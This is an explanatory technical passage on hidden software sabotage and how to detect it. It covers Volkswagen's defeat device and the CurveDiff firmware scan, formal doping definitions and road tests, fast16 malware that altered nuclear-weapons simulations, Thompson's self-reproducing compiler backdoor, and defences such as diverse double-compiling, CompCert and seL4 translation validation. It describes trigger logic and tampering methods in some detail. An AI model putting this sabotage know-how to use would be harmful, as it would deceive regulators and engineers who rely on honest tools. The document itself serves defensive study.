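The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars ran the exhaust-cleaning equipment properly during the official emissions test and cut it back when the car was evidently doing something else. A saboteur usually wants a hidden trigger to be rare, so that ordinary tests will not set it off, but the condition for this bad behaviour held on most road journeys and never in the laboratory. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of evading its tests. In some cases the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases that diesel engines produce in large amounts.

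The cars ran the software that the manufacturer had released, so comparing it with the official release would have found nothing wrong. Detecting the defeat device required examining what the software did. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) give the fullest technical account in *How They Did It*. They reverse-engineered the engine software and then searched hundreds of other versions for the same cheat.

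### A test with a published script

Regulators measured emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn. The driver follows a set speed for every second of the test. The American FTP-75 cycle, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the whole profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test, so manufacturers also know what the car's sensors will register during one.

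Volkswagen's motive came from a trade-off between NOx and soot. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but it was required to last 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road made the filter last longer but increased NOx emissions.

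US law defines a defeat device as a mechanism that makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet. The law allows exceptions, such as when starting the engine or protecting it from damage. Engine software can therefore lawfully reduce emission controls in some conditions, so a reviewer who finds a switch in the code that does this still has to work out what it is for.

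Defeat devices existed before Volkswagen's. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the legal limits. Emissions tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### How the software ruled out a test

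The Volkswagen software initially treated a journey as a test if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which is true of nearly every start. It then checked for signs that the car was being driven on the road. This default reduced the risk of detection, because mistaking a test for a road journey could have exposed the scheme, while the opposite error only made the car run cleanly for a while.

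Early versions relied on simple evidence, such as how long ago the driver had first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, or how many times the engine had turned. In software dated May 2007, Contag and colleagues first found a more precise method, which compared the distance driven with stored curves. Each known test had a pair of curves giving the least and greatest distance the car could have covered at time t if it were following that test:

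`lower(t) ≤ distance driven ≤ upper(t)`

Suppose one pair of curves allows a distance of between 4.5 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that has covered 8 kilometres by then is not on that test, so the software rules the test out for the rest of the journey. Once it has ruled out every test on its list, it switches to road mode. The list had five pairs of curves in 2007, seven by early 2009 and ten in some later versions.

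Some of the later curves were loose. One pair in a Volkswagen Passat fitted ten different test cycles, so it could presumably have fitted many ordinary journeys too. To compensate, the software also checked the steering for some tests. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for about a second, the software ruled those tests out, because a car on a dynamometer doesn't turn corners. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four versions, three of which seem to date from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

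The result was a single value, 1 for a test and 0 for the road. Other parts of the software used it to choose between two sets of constants, such as those for the amount of fuel injected or exhaust recirculated. Bosch's documents from 2005 list one or two subsystems that used the value. By 2009, some versions of the software had ten.

### Bosch's code and Volkswagen's numbers

Bosch, the German parts supplier, built the engine computer and wrote its software. Carmakers adapted it to each model by setting thousands of constants, a process called calibration. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it, and no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code.

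The code reads two curves, compares the results with the distance driven and stores the outcome. A reader can tell only from the numbers in the curves that its purpose is to detect an emissions test. A carmaker could also disable a pair of curves by setting the upper one to zero and the lower one to its maximum, so that no journey would match. The same program could therefore detect ten tests or none, depending entirely on its data.

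The coverage analysis that aviation uses to find code without a requirement would have had trouble detecting the defeat device, because the function had a written specification. Bosch described it in a block diagram under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests engine noise. In one 2009 edition, the diagram is on page 3,102 of 8,771. A reviewer who traced the code back to that page would have found that the code matched the diagram. The fault was in the specification and the calibration, and regulators who only measured exhaust gas did not see either of them.

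### Searching 963 firmware images

After working out by hand how the device operated, Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a tool that searches for it automatically. CurveDiff analyzes firmware images, the complete files of instructions and constants loaded into an engine computer, and needs no source code. Because the analysis is static, nobody has to find a journey that triggers the switch.

CurveDiff first turns the image back into readable processor instructions and locates the routine that looks up a value on a stored curve. This routine belongs to the computer's operating system, so it changes little from one image to the next. The tool then rewrites each function so that every variable receives a value only once, which makes it easy to trace where a value came from and where it goes. Many parts of an engine program look up curves for ordinary reasons, so CurveDiff searches for pairs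 of look-ups with three features:

- Both use the same input, which in the defeat device is the time since the engine started.
- They read different curves.
- Their results meet in a comparison that checks whether some third value lies between them.

When the tool finds such a pair, it extracts the two curves and compares them with published test cycles. The cycles list speeds, so the tool adds these up to get distance. It reports a match if the first 90% of the test fits between the curves. It ignores the rest because some of Volkswagen's curves stopped following the test shortly before the end, when a switch to road mode would hardly have affected the measured emissions.

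Contag and colleagues ran CurveDiff on 963 images, which came partly from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and partly from car enthusiasts who modify engine software. Twenty exceeded a seven-minute limit and 19 failed in the disassembler, leaving 924. (The paper's introduction gives 926, but 963 minus 39 is 924.) Of these, 406, or 44%, contained a defeat device. At least one pair of curves was active in 333 of them, while the other 73 had the code but all its curves were disabled. A successful analysis typically took 105 seconds, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

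The recogniser could be present without changing anything, so the team also traced its effect on exhaust recirculation. In at least 268 of the 406 images, the test-or-road value could alter the amount of exhaust recirculated, and in 247 of those the team confirmed from the stored constants that it did. This is good evidence for one subsystem, and the number of images in which the recogniser had some effect may well be higher. The 44% figure is a poor guide to how common cheating was among diesel cars in general, because the team collected whatever images it could get and nearly all came from one group of manufacturers.

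Some of the matching images date from as late as October 2016, a year after the EPA's accusation. They still contained the code and the curves, though other settings may have changed what the device did.

### What CurveDiff had to know

CurveDiff did not need the manufacturer's documentation for each firmware image, but it depended on much earlier work. Contag and colleagues had to know the processor, how Bosch's software arranged its memory, how to recognise the curve routine, and the units in which the curves stored time and distance. They also needed a list of official test cycles. Most importantly, they already knew that the cheat compared distance with time, because they and earlier researchers had worked this out by hand.

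A search for test curves would miss a cheat that relied on something else, such as a timer. Contag and colleagues found a timer but no test curves in the Fiat 500X, which used the same family of Bosch computers. The car has a catalyst that stores NOx and must regularly burn it off, which uses extra fuel and adds soot. Its software had two sets of rules for starting this cleaning, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules stopped applying 1,600 seconds after the engine started, by which time the 1,180-second European test of the time would have ended, and cleaning then became less frequent. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the paper appeared.

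The Fiat software ran the emission controls properly for longer than a test lasts, without detecting whether a test was under way. A search for timers would find far too many harmless ones, so an analyst would have to trace each timer's effect on the emission controls and judge whether it was justified. Contag and colleagues suggest this kind of data tracing as future work. They also note that CurveDiff examines one function at a time, so a programmer who knew about the tool might defeat it by splitting the comparison across two functions.

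### A definition of doped software

*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) tries to define this kind of dishonesty, which it calls software doping, without reference to any particular trick. In doped software, as the paper describes it, the manufacturer has deliberately included a hidden function to serve someone's interest against that of the user or society. The paper's simplest example is a printer that rejects compatible ink cartridges from other brands.

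Intention is hard to establish from software. Because of a fault, which Apple later corrected, an update disabled iPhones that unauthorised shops had repaired. Many people assumed Apple had done it on purpose. The formal definitions therefore leave out intention and compare how a program behaves in situations where it should behave similarly.

The first definition in *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) covers the printer. A program is clean if, for every standard input, it gives the same output whichever compatible part is fitted. Volkswagen's software would count as clean under this definition, because the only standard input for a diesel car is the official test, and the software behaved correctly on that test.

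Their second definition, robust cleanness, extends the requirement to inputs near the standard one. It needs a way to measure the distance between two inputs, another for outputs, and two limits. If an input stays within distance κ_i of a standard input, the output must stay within κ_o of the standard output. (The letters are the Greek kappa, with i for input and o for output.) For a car, take v(j) as the official speed at second j, v′(j) as the speed in some other drive, and o and o′ as the emissions from the two drives. If the car always responds in the same way to the same drive, the condition at every second k is:

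`if |v′(j) − v(j)| ≤ κ_i for every j up to k, then |o′(k) − o(k)| ≤ κ_o`

Suppose a car emits 70 mg of NOx per kilometre on the official cycle, and the limits are a 15 km/h difference in speed and a 100 mg/km difference in emissions. A second drive must stay within 15 km/h of the official speed at every moment, so when the official speed is 50 km/h, it may be anywhere from 35 to 65 km/h. If the car emits 150 mg/km on that drive, the difference is 80 mg/km and the car meets the condition. If it emits 400 mg/km, the difference is 330 mg/km and the software is doped under the definition.

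Suppose a third drive follows a motorway for an hour and produces 2,000 mg/km. The definition allows this because the speeds are nowhere near those of the test. A manufacturer could therefore write software that cheats only after the speed has differed from the official cycle by more than 15 km/h. Such software would be robustly clean, yet it would pollute on most real journeys. If a driver is 16 km/h too fast for one second, the condition no longer applies to the rest of that drive, even if the driver then returns to the official speed.

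D'Argenio and colleagues stop at κ_i because other requirements may properly take precedence far from standard conditions. For example, a battery that does not charge from an unfamiliar charger may be preventing damage if the current is much higher than normal. They also offer a more flexible version, f-cleanness, in which the permitted difference in output depends on the difference in input. A regulator could, for instance, allow 10 mg/km of extra NOx for each km/h of difference in speed, which would avoid a sudden cutoff beyond which no limit applies.

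Robust cleanness also reduces the need to state requirements in advance, because the car's behaviour in the official test supplies most of them. Testers don't need to know how the exhaust system works or guess what the trigger is. However, a single drive can never reveal a violation, because the definition compares two drives.

Someone with the source code can turn that comparison into an ordinary proof by joining two copies of the program and proving that their outputs stay close whenever their inputs do. D'Argenio and colleagues did this for a toy emission controller. Its input is a throttle setting x between 0 and 2, and the official test covers only settings up to 1. The honest version emits x/2. The dishonest version does the same up to 1 but emits x²/2 above that. They allowed emissions to differ by at most half the difference in throttle, which is 0.25 between settings of 1 and 1.5.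 The honest version's emissions rise by exactly that much, but the dishonest version's rise by 0.625, so the proof succeeds only for the honest version.

### A doping test on a Nissan van

Outsiders rarely have the source code, so Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a way to test the finished car. The tester records what the car does on the official cycle, generates other drives within κ_i of it, and checks each result against κ_o. They proved that a robustly clean system passes every such test, provided its behaviour includes the recorded standard. A failure therefore establishes a violation, but a pass proves much less because each test covers only one of the car's many possible behaviours.

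They tried it on a Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine, approved under the Euro 6 standard. The reference was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the official European test when the scandal broke. They set κ_i at 15 km/h and κ_o at 180 mg/km, fixed the car to a dynamometer and measured its exhaust with a portable analyser. A human driver then drove the official cycle and two variations:

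| Drive | Change to the official cycle | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEDC | None | 180 | – | Reference |
| PowerNEDC | Four accelerations at 1.5 instead of 0.94 m/s² | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| SineNEDC | Speed rises and falls by up to 5 km/h around the official value | 584 | 404 | Fail |

Gentle variations in speed more than tripled the van's NOx emissions. The engine apparently did not burn more fuel, since carbon dioxide emissions fell from 189 to 182 grams per kilometre. The van's software therefore met the researchers' definition of doped software.

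The result is striking, but it doesn't show that anyone programmed the van to recognise the NEDC. Constantly changing speed may disrupt exhaust recirculation even without cheating, and the paper gives one measurement for each drive. The reference figure is also odd, since 180 mg/km is more than twice the Euro 6 laboratory limit of 80. Biewer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of calibration and of the optimisations a manufacturer would make before an official test. The reference matters because the method compares the van's emissions only with its own reference figure. If defeat software failed to recognise the test in the researchers' laboratory, emissions would be high in both drives, and the difference might be small enough to pass.

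A human driver can also break the 15 km/h limit through timing alone. A driver who starts a five-second acceleration of 0.94 m/s² five seconds late is briefly about 17 km/h slower than the official cycle, even if everything else is right. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) therefore adds a time tolerance, which lets each moment in one drive match any moment within a few seconds of it in the other. The same applies to the outputs. This makes the comparison fairer but adds two more numbers to choose.

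### Who chooses the thresholds

The choice of κ_i and κ_o can determine whether a program counts as clean. D'Argenio and colleagues showed that the dishonest version of the toy controller violates robust cleanness when κ_i is 2 and κ_o is 1. But a κ_i of 2 covers the entire range of the throttle. If κ_i is reduced to 0.2, the dishonest version can produce a difference of at most 0.22, well below the limit, so it counts as clean.

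The Nissan result is less sensitive to the choice of κ_o. The wobbling drive would have failed with any κ_o below 404 mg/km, more than twice the value the researchers picked. The margin was smaller for the input limit, κ_i. They intended the speed to differ by only 5 km/h, but with a human driving it differed by almost 14, so the drive would not have counted if they had set κ_i at 10 km/h.

Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish their own thresholds, and perhaps even advertise them, so that buyers could compare cars. Alternatively, the authorities could set them as part of environmental law. The second option seems much sounder for catching cheats, because a dishonest manufacturer would choose a κ_i just small enough to exclude its trigger. Where no official thresholds exist, the researchers propose choosing very generous ones. If a car still fails, the manufacturer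 will find it hard to blame the choice of thresholds.

Publishing the thresholds creates a further problem, because a manufacturer who knows that testers will stay within 15 km/h of the official cycle can write software that meets the emissions limits within that range and exceeds them outside it. Such testing is still an improvement, because the software has to meet the limits over a much wider range of driving, but many ordinary journeys would remain outside that range.

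### Taking the test onto the road

European regulators responded to the scandal partly by adding real driving emissions (RDE) tests, which take place on public roads, and by replacing the NEDC laboratory cycle with the more realistic WLTC (Biewer, Baum et al., 2023). The RDE tests were the more important change, because the WLTC is still a single published cycle that software could recognise in the same way as the NEDC.

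A road test removes most of the conditions Volkswagen's software relied on. Traffic and junctions make each trip different, so the distance travelled soon falls outside the stored curves, and the driver has to steer. The software would then switch to road mode while the analyser was still measuring. A trip well over 27 minutes long would also expose the Fiat's timer. Almost any driving other than the official test would trigger Volkswagen's switch to road mode, so testing on the road was a simple and effective response.

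Road tests do not fully prevent this kind of cheating. The rules define a valid road test largely by speed and acceleration, as Biewer, Baum and colleagues explain, and an engine computer has data on both. In principle, software could keep emissions low for as long as the current trip might still qualify as a test. Such software would have to keep emissions low on many more journeys than Volkswagen's did, which would remove much of the benefit of cheating.

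The road rules also allow more pollution than the laboratory rules. The laboratory limit for NOx is 80 mg/km, while Biewer, Baum and colleagues give road limits of 168 mg/km for cars admitted in 2020 or earlier and 120 mg/km for later ones. The differences of 88 and 40 mg/km gave them a less arbitrary way to choose κ_o.

### Monitoring by phone

Official road tests need expensive equipment, and regulators can test only a small share of cars. *RTLola on Board* (2021) presents LolaDrives, a phone app that lets ordinary drivers run a cheap version of these tests. The app is a runtime monitor that reads data from the car's diagnostic port during a trip and checks them against the road-test rules.

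Biewer, Baum and colleagues used the app to record trips in two Audi A6 diesels, one admitted in 2020 and the other in 2021. They wanted to find the drive with the worst emissions within 15 km/h of the NEDC, without months of dynamometer testing. From the recordings they built a simple predictor, which estimates the NOx at a given speed and acceleration by averaging readings taken in similar conditions. A search program then tried up to 3,000 variations of the cycle, moving towards those with predicted emissions furthest from the reference.

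For the 2020 car, the predictor gave 86 mg/km on the official cycle. Adding the allowance of 88 mg/km set the limit at 174 mg/km. The search found a drive with a predicted 182 mg/km, so the car failed by 8 mg/km. For the 2021 car, the predictor gave 9 mg/km on the official cycle, and the worst drive found in 100 separate searches had a predicted value of only 11 mg/km.

The second result offers some reassurance, but the first is weak evidence of doping. The predictor treats readings as similar if their accelerations differ by up to 2 m/s², so it can barely distinguish the NEDC's acceleration of 0.94 m/s² from the 1.5 m/s² that the Nissan's driver used in the PowerNEDC. An error of 8 mg/km would not be surprising. The researchers propose driving the worst cycle on the real car, correcting the predictor if it was wrong and searching again, but they left this for later work.

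Both the app and the predictor also depend on the car for their measurements. The NOx readings arrive through the diagnostic port, where software that cheats on emissions could also report false values. The portable analyser on the Nissan sampled the exhaust gas directly, so the engine software could alter the readings only by changing the exhaust itself.

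## fast16 and the compiler problem: tampering with the tools

Engineers rely on other programs to build and check their software. A simulator predicts how the aircraft will respond to the altitude-hold function, a compiler turns the function's source code into a binary, and an analyser or prover looks for faults. Someone who tampers with one of these tools can change what the engineers see, or what the aircraft runs, without touching the function's source. SentinelLABS's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026), which the security company SentinelOne released in April, describes fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with engineering simulators.

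### What fast16 altered

The malware consists mainly of a carrier program, which installs and spreads it, and a Windows driver called fast16.sys, which does the sabotage. The driver loads when the computer starts and sits between the disk and the programs that use it. When Windows reads a program into memory, the driver compares the program's instructions with 101 stored rules and rewrites some of those that match. It does not change the program's file on the disk. An engineer who moved the disk to a clean computer and hashed the simulator would have found it genuine, although listing every driver on the disk would have shown an unfamiliar one.

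The driver ignores any program that lacks a marker left by Intel's compiler. SentinelLABS turned the rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and they were tools for precise calculation in fields such as physics and civil engineering. One of the inserted blocks only rescales numbers, which is of no use for stealing data.

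In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two of the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs that simulate crashes, impacts and explosions. One of the alterations to LS-DYNA takes effect only when three conditions hold:

- The user has chosen one of three mathematical models meant for high explosives.
- Certain quantities in the simulation have reached five times their initial value.
- The density of the simulated material has reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

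Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³. Symantec concludes that the target was uranium under the shock of an implosion, and therefore research on nuclear weapons. Above the threshold, the inserted code scales down the calculated stresses, which represent the pressure in the material. The reduction follows a straight line that would reach 1% of the true value at 60 g/cm³:

`altered pressure = true pressure × (1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30)`

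At 30.3 g/cm³ the pressure is about 1% too low, at 31.5 about 5% and at 33 about 10%. The curve has no sudden jump at the threshold. A car-crash simulation on the same infected computer would give correct results, so testing the program on standard crash problems would not reveal the tampering.

### Where the analyses differ

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis from April, had already worked out that fast16 leaves values unchanged up to one point, lowers them linearly after it and then holds them constant. It could not identify which physical quantity was altered or prove that LS-DYNA was a target. But the constants it extracted include 19.0, which is close to uranium's normal density, and 48.0 and 60.0, which are among the densities at which Symantec found that the reductions end. This close agreement between the two analyses leaves little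 doubt about the mechanism.

Analysts agree less about the purpose. SentinelLABS, which named three possible target programs (LS-DYNA, a Chinese building-design suite and a Portuguese water-modelling program), suggested that small errors could slow research, wear out engineered systems or even contribute to a catastrophe. Reversemode guessed that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was. The physicist David Albright, interviewed for Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), thinks the malware made sound designs look like failures so that engineers would waste time and resources trying to fix them. He doubts that the false results ever reached real hardware.

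Symantec does not settle how the tampering would affect users. When its researchers ran an altered simulation, the material compressed more than it should have, presumably because material with less internal pressure resists less. This does not fit well with Albright's explanation, in which engineers conclude that they have not compressed the core enough. An expert might also notice the inconsistency between low pressure and high compression.

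The users may well have noticed that their results were wrong. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulators, and the developers seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec suggests the users went back to the older version when their results looked wrong. If so, they suspected the simulator and kept using the infected computers. Albright believes the target was Iran, based on the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the developers needed. The case is circumstantial, and nobody has published evidence of what fast16 did to an actual project.

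### Repeating the calculation next door

An engineer who doubts a result can run the same calculation on another computer. SentinelLABS notes that this would expose fast16 if the second computer were clean, and that spreading the malware made a clean one harder to find. Two engineers on the same network could therefore get the same wrong answer and treat the agreement as confirmation. The carrier copied itself to other Windows computers through shared folders, using weak administrator passwords. Symantec found that it also used the identity of whoever was logged on, and that it spread only to local network addresses. It would not install itself on a computer with traces of any of 18 security products.

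Like two control channels loaded with the same altered file, two infected computers do not fail independently. The second calculation must therefore differ from the first in every part the attacker may have reached. Here, it would probably have been enough to use a computer that had never been on the network, or a version of the simulator for another operating system, since the driver works only on Windows. Antivirus software would have been little help, even much later. In October 2017, someone uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and SentinelLABS found that only one product flagged it in 2026.

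The same kind of deception could work against control software. An altered simulator could make a dangerous value of the altitude-hold constant k look stable, and an altered prover could display "proved" for a function that makes the aircraft dive. Any check that runs on a compromised machine can return a false result, even if its method is sound. Compilers are an even more valuable target because they produce the instructions the aircraft runs.

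### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the best-known attack on a compiler in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He built the attack from two facts about programs.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any other text the programmer includes. A compiler's binary can also contain information that has disappeared from its source. For example, C programmers write `\v` for a character called the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. The first compiler to support `\v` needs the number 11 in its source. Once that compiler exists, programmers can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the binary will supply the number when it compiles the new source. Every later version will translate `\v` correctly, although the source no longer contains its code number.

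The attack uses malicious code in place of the 11:

1. The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler's source. The first recognises a target program and inserts a change into it. The second recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces.
2. The attacker compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. The attacker restores the original source.

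From then on, any new compiler built from the clean source with the official compiler contains both pieces. Thompson targeted the Unix login program, which would then accept a password he chose. A saboteur could instead target altitude hold and add `and not (hours > 4,000)` to the decision that engages it.

A reviewer who reads the function will not find the condition, because it is not in the source. A source-level proof misses it too. The proof is correct about what the source does under the rules of C, but the aircraft runs a binary that does something else. Coverage analysis of the source also misses the condition, and tests of the binary would meet it only by chance. An expert could still read the binary's instructions, but *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) reports that Thompson's demonstration also corrupted the disassembler, the program that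 displays them.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the idea before Thompson did, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force that he had read. Thompson tried it out on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake of his made the compiler grow by one byte every time the group recompiled it. They noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying part broke, apparently without realising what it was.

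Attackers have succeeded with much simpler methods. In 2015, iPhone developers downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode development tools, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps. Self-reproducing compiler attacks are also fragile, since a change to the target program or the compiler can stop the attacker's patterns from matching. Wheeler notes that an attacker can compensate by including many patterns.

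### Diverse double-compiling, step by step

Recompiling a suspect compiler with itself proves little, because a compiler with Thompson's backdoor will reproduce itself exactly. Compiling its source with a different compiler and comparing the results is also inconclusive, since even two untampered compilers nearly always produce different binaries from the same source. Henry Spencer suggested a way around this problem in 1998, and David A. Wheeler developed it into a full method called diverse double-compiling.

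Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and a second compiler T. Suppose that when a program doubles a number, A's source prescribes an ADD instruction, whereas T uses a SHIFT instruction that gives the same answer. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Compile s with T. The result, stage 1, contains SHIFT instructions because T produced it. But it behaves as s prescribes, so when it compiles another program, it writes ADD.
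2. Compile s again, this time with stage 1. The result, stage 2, contains ADD instructions and also writes ADD.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

| Compiler | Produced by | Instructions it contains | Instructions it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | T, from s | SHIFT | ADD |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1, from s | ADD | ADD |
| A, if honest | An earlier copy of A, from s | ADD | ADD |
| A, if tampered with | A tampered copy of A, from s | ADD and the hidden code | ADD, plus hidden code in chosen programs |

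A is identical to stage 2 unless it has been tampered with, in which case the two differ because the hidden code was never in s and T would not have added it. This simple version assumes that A's developers compiled it with a copy of itself. If they used a different parent compiler, the tester compiles the parent's source in step 1 and A's source in step 2.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), formally proves that, under certain assumptions, a match means the source and binary correspond. The method also worked on real compilers. Wheeler used GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, to check a small one called tcc. The first comparison failed because tcc mishandled certain numbers and never set two unused bytes to a fixed value, neither of which was sabotage. After Wheeler corrected both, the files matched exactly. In a second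 trial, on a Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted, the comparison failed as it should, and the differences revealed code that looked for a login program.

A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and explaining it may take a lot of work. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check that source for sabotage.

The tester also has to trust T, but T may be slow, full of bugs or even malicious, as long as nothing in it affects the result of this one compilation. The tester can choose T after the attacker has finished, or write it privately. In practice, testers may choose compilers that are too similar. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler designed as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, got identical results on three Linux distributions. But, as Wheeler notes, all three used versions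 of GCC and shared many other components.

Finally, the machines that compile and compare the files must be sound. Malware that worked like fast16 would leave the compiler's file intact and alter the compiler only as it loaded. The file would pass diverse double-compiling on a clean machine while the infected machine kept producing sabotaged binaries.

### Reproducible builds

Building the product again elsewhere can catch that kind of infection. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets an identical binary. Ginn's comparison of a rebuilt program with one that has flown for years depends on this property. If a manufacturer and an independent laboratory both build altitude hold and the files differ by even one byte, either an input differs or something has interfered with one of the builds.

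Developers first have to remove every accidental source of variation, such as timestamps, random numbers and the order in which parallel tasks finish. Many organisations also fail to record exactly what went into a build. Wheeler tried repeatedly to recreate the GCC binary that came with Fedora Linux, but gave up because the project had not kept enough information. He had to build a new GCC for the experiment.

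Reproducible builds would have helped against the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which malware on a build machine inserted a backdoor into the product. They would not help against Thompson's compiler if both builders used it, because both would produce the same sabotaged files. Comparing the files also cannot detect sabotage in the source code. Diverse double-compiling can check the compiler that the builders share, but it requires reproducibility.

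This works best for open-source software, where anyone can repeat the build. Aircraft and plant suppliers rarely publish their source, so the second builder would have to be a regulator, a customer or a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Whoever relies on the result has to trust that the two builders are not colluding, that no attacker has compromised both, and that the tools they share are sound.

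### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

Another response is to prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria wrote CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that a computer has checked step by step. In simplified form, the theorem is:

`if CompCert turns source S into assembly code C, and S has no undefined behaviour, then everything C can do is something S allows`

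Undefined behaviour is any operation that the C language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Astrée rules out much of it by proving that a program has no runtime errors. CompCert translates the program through a series of intermediate languages, and its correctness proof shows that each translation preserves the program's meaning if the source has no undefined behaviour. A proof that the altitude-hold source never points the aircraft away from its target then also holds for the assembly code.

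The proof has helped prevent mistakes in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs and found errors in every compiler they tested. The few errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. They found no wrong translations in the proved parts after six years of processor time.

The proof is weaker against deliberate tampering, because it covers CompCert's source code, while people run its binary. CompCert's developers wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Rocq translates that code into OCaml, and the ordinary OCaml compiler produces the binary. If a saboteur had corrupted the OCaml compiler as Thompson described, it could insert hidden code into CompCert's binary, and the theorem would still be true of the source. The main proof also doesn't cover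 the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's output into the finished program.

Diverse double-compiling can close part of this gap. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer applied it to version 4.07 of the OCaml compiler in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) and got a matching result. The developers of CakeML, a proved compiler for a related language, went further. They ran the compiler inside their proof assistant to produce its own binary and a proof that the binary is correct. Users then depend on the proof assistant and the machine running it, but no longer need a conventional compiler to translate the proved one.

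### seL4: checking the binary itself

Translation validation checks the output of each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein used it in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C source already had a proof of correctness. They compiled seL4 with unmodified GCC and set out to prove that the binary correctly implemented the source.

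One tool translates the C source into mathematical logic, and another translates the binary, using a detailed model of what each ARM instruction does. The method converts both translations into graphs that show the order of operations, then compares them one function at a time. For a function without loops, a solver looks for any input that would make the two versions behave differently. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent. Loops also require a proof that if the two versions agree after one pass, they will agree after the next.

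Suppose GCC replaced a multiplication in altitude hold with a shift and an addition. The solver would confirm that the results are always equal and accept the change. If GCC added the condition on service hours, the two versions would differ for every unit past 4,000 hours, and the proof would fail. The check needs only the source as a reference, so it works even if nobody suspects a trigger or a malicious compiler, which makes it a particularly good answer to Thompson.

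The work covered all the functions in the original proof, from about 9,500 lines of C, at GCC's first level of optimisation. At the second level, where the compiler rearranges code more aggressively, it covered most of them. It left out routines written directly in assembly language and some operations that control hardware, so it would have missed instructions hidden there. The solver may also fail to verify a faithful translation that is too complicated, and the developers then have to simplify the code or use less optimisation.

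The team must still trust the processor model, the interpretation of C, the solvers and the tools that prepare problems for them. An attacker who knew which solver the team used could tamper with it to make it accept one particular false equivalence. Running several solvers on separate machines makes that harder. The proof of the C code generated by NASA's Copilot also checks the output of each run, but one stage earlier.

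### Qualifying tools under DO-330

Aviation guidance is more administrative. DO-330, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C, describes how to qualify a tool, which means justifying reliance on its output without checking that output in some other way. The effort required depends on the level of the aircraft software and on the harm the tool could do. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

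| Level of the aircraft software | The tool could insert an error | The tool could miss an error, and its use also replaces other checks | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator whose output nobody reviews could need TQL-1, which requires evidence about as thorough as that for level A flight software. Developers usually do not qualify the compiler, because they test the binary it produces. That is reasonable for ordinary compiler bugs, which tend to show up in tests, but not for a hidden trigger.

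At TQL-5, the developer states what the tool should do in the project and shows by testing that it does so. The required evidence does not include the tool's design or source code. An analyser that worked correctly except on a saboteur's function would pass. So would an analyser on a machine infected with something like fast16, if the malware recognised that function and did not affect the test cases.

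Qualification fixes the tool's version, settings and operating environment, which provides a reference for later identity checks. Beyond that, the developer is relying on the tool's supplier, the people who wrote the tests, and the machine that runs the tool after qualification.

### Small proof checkers

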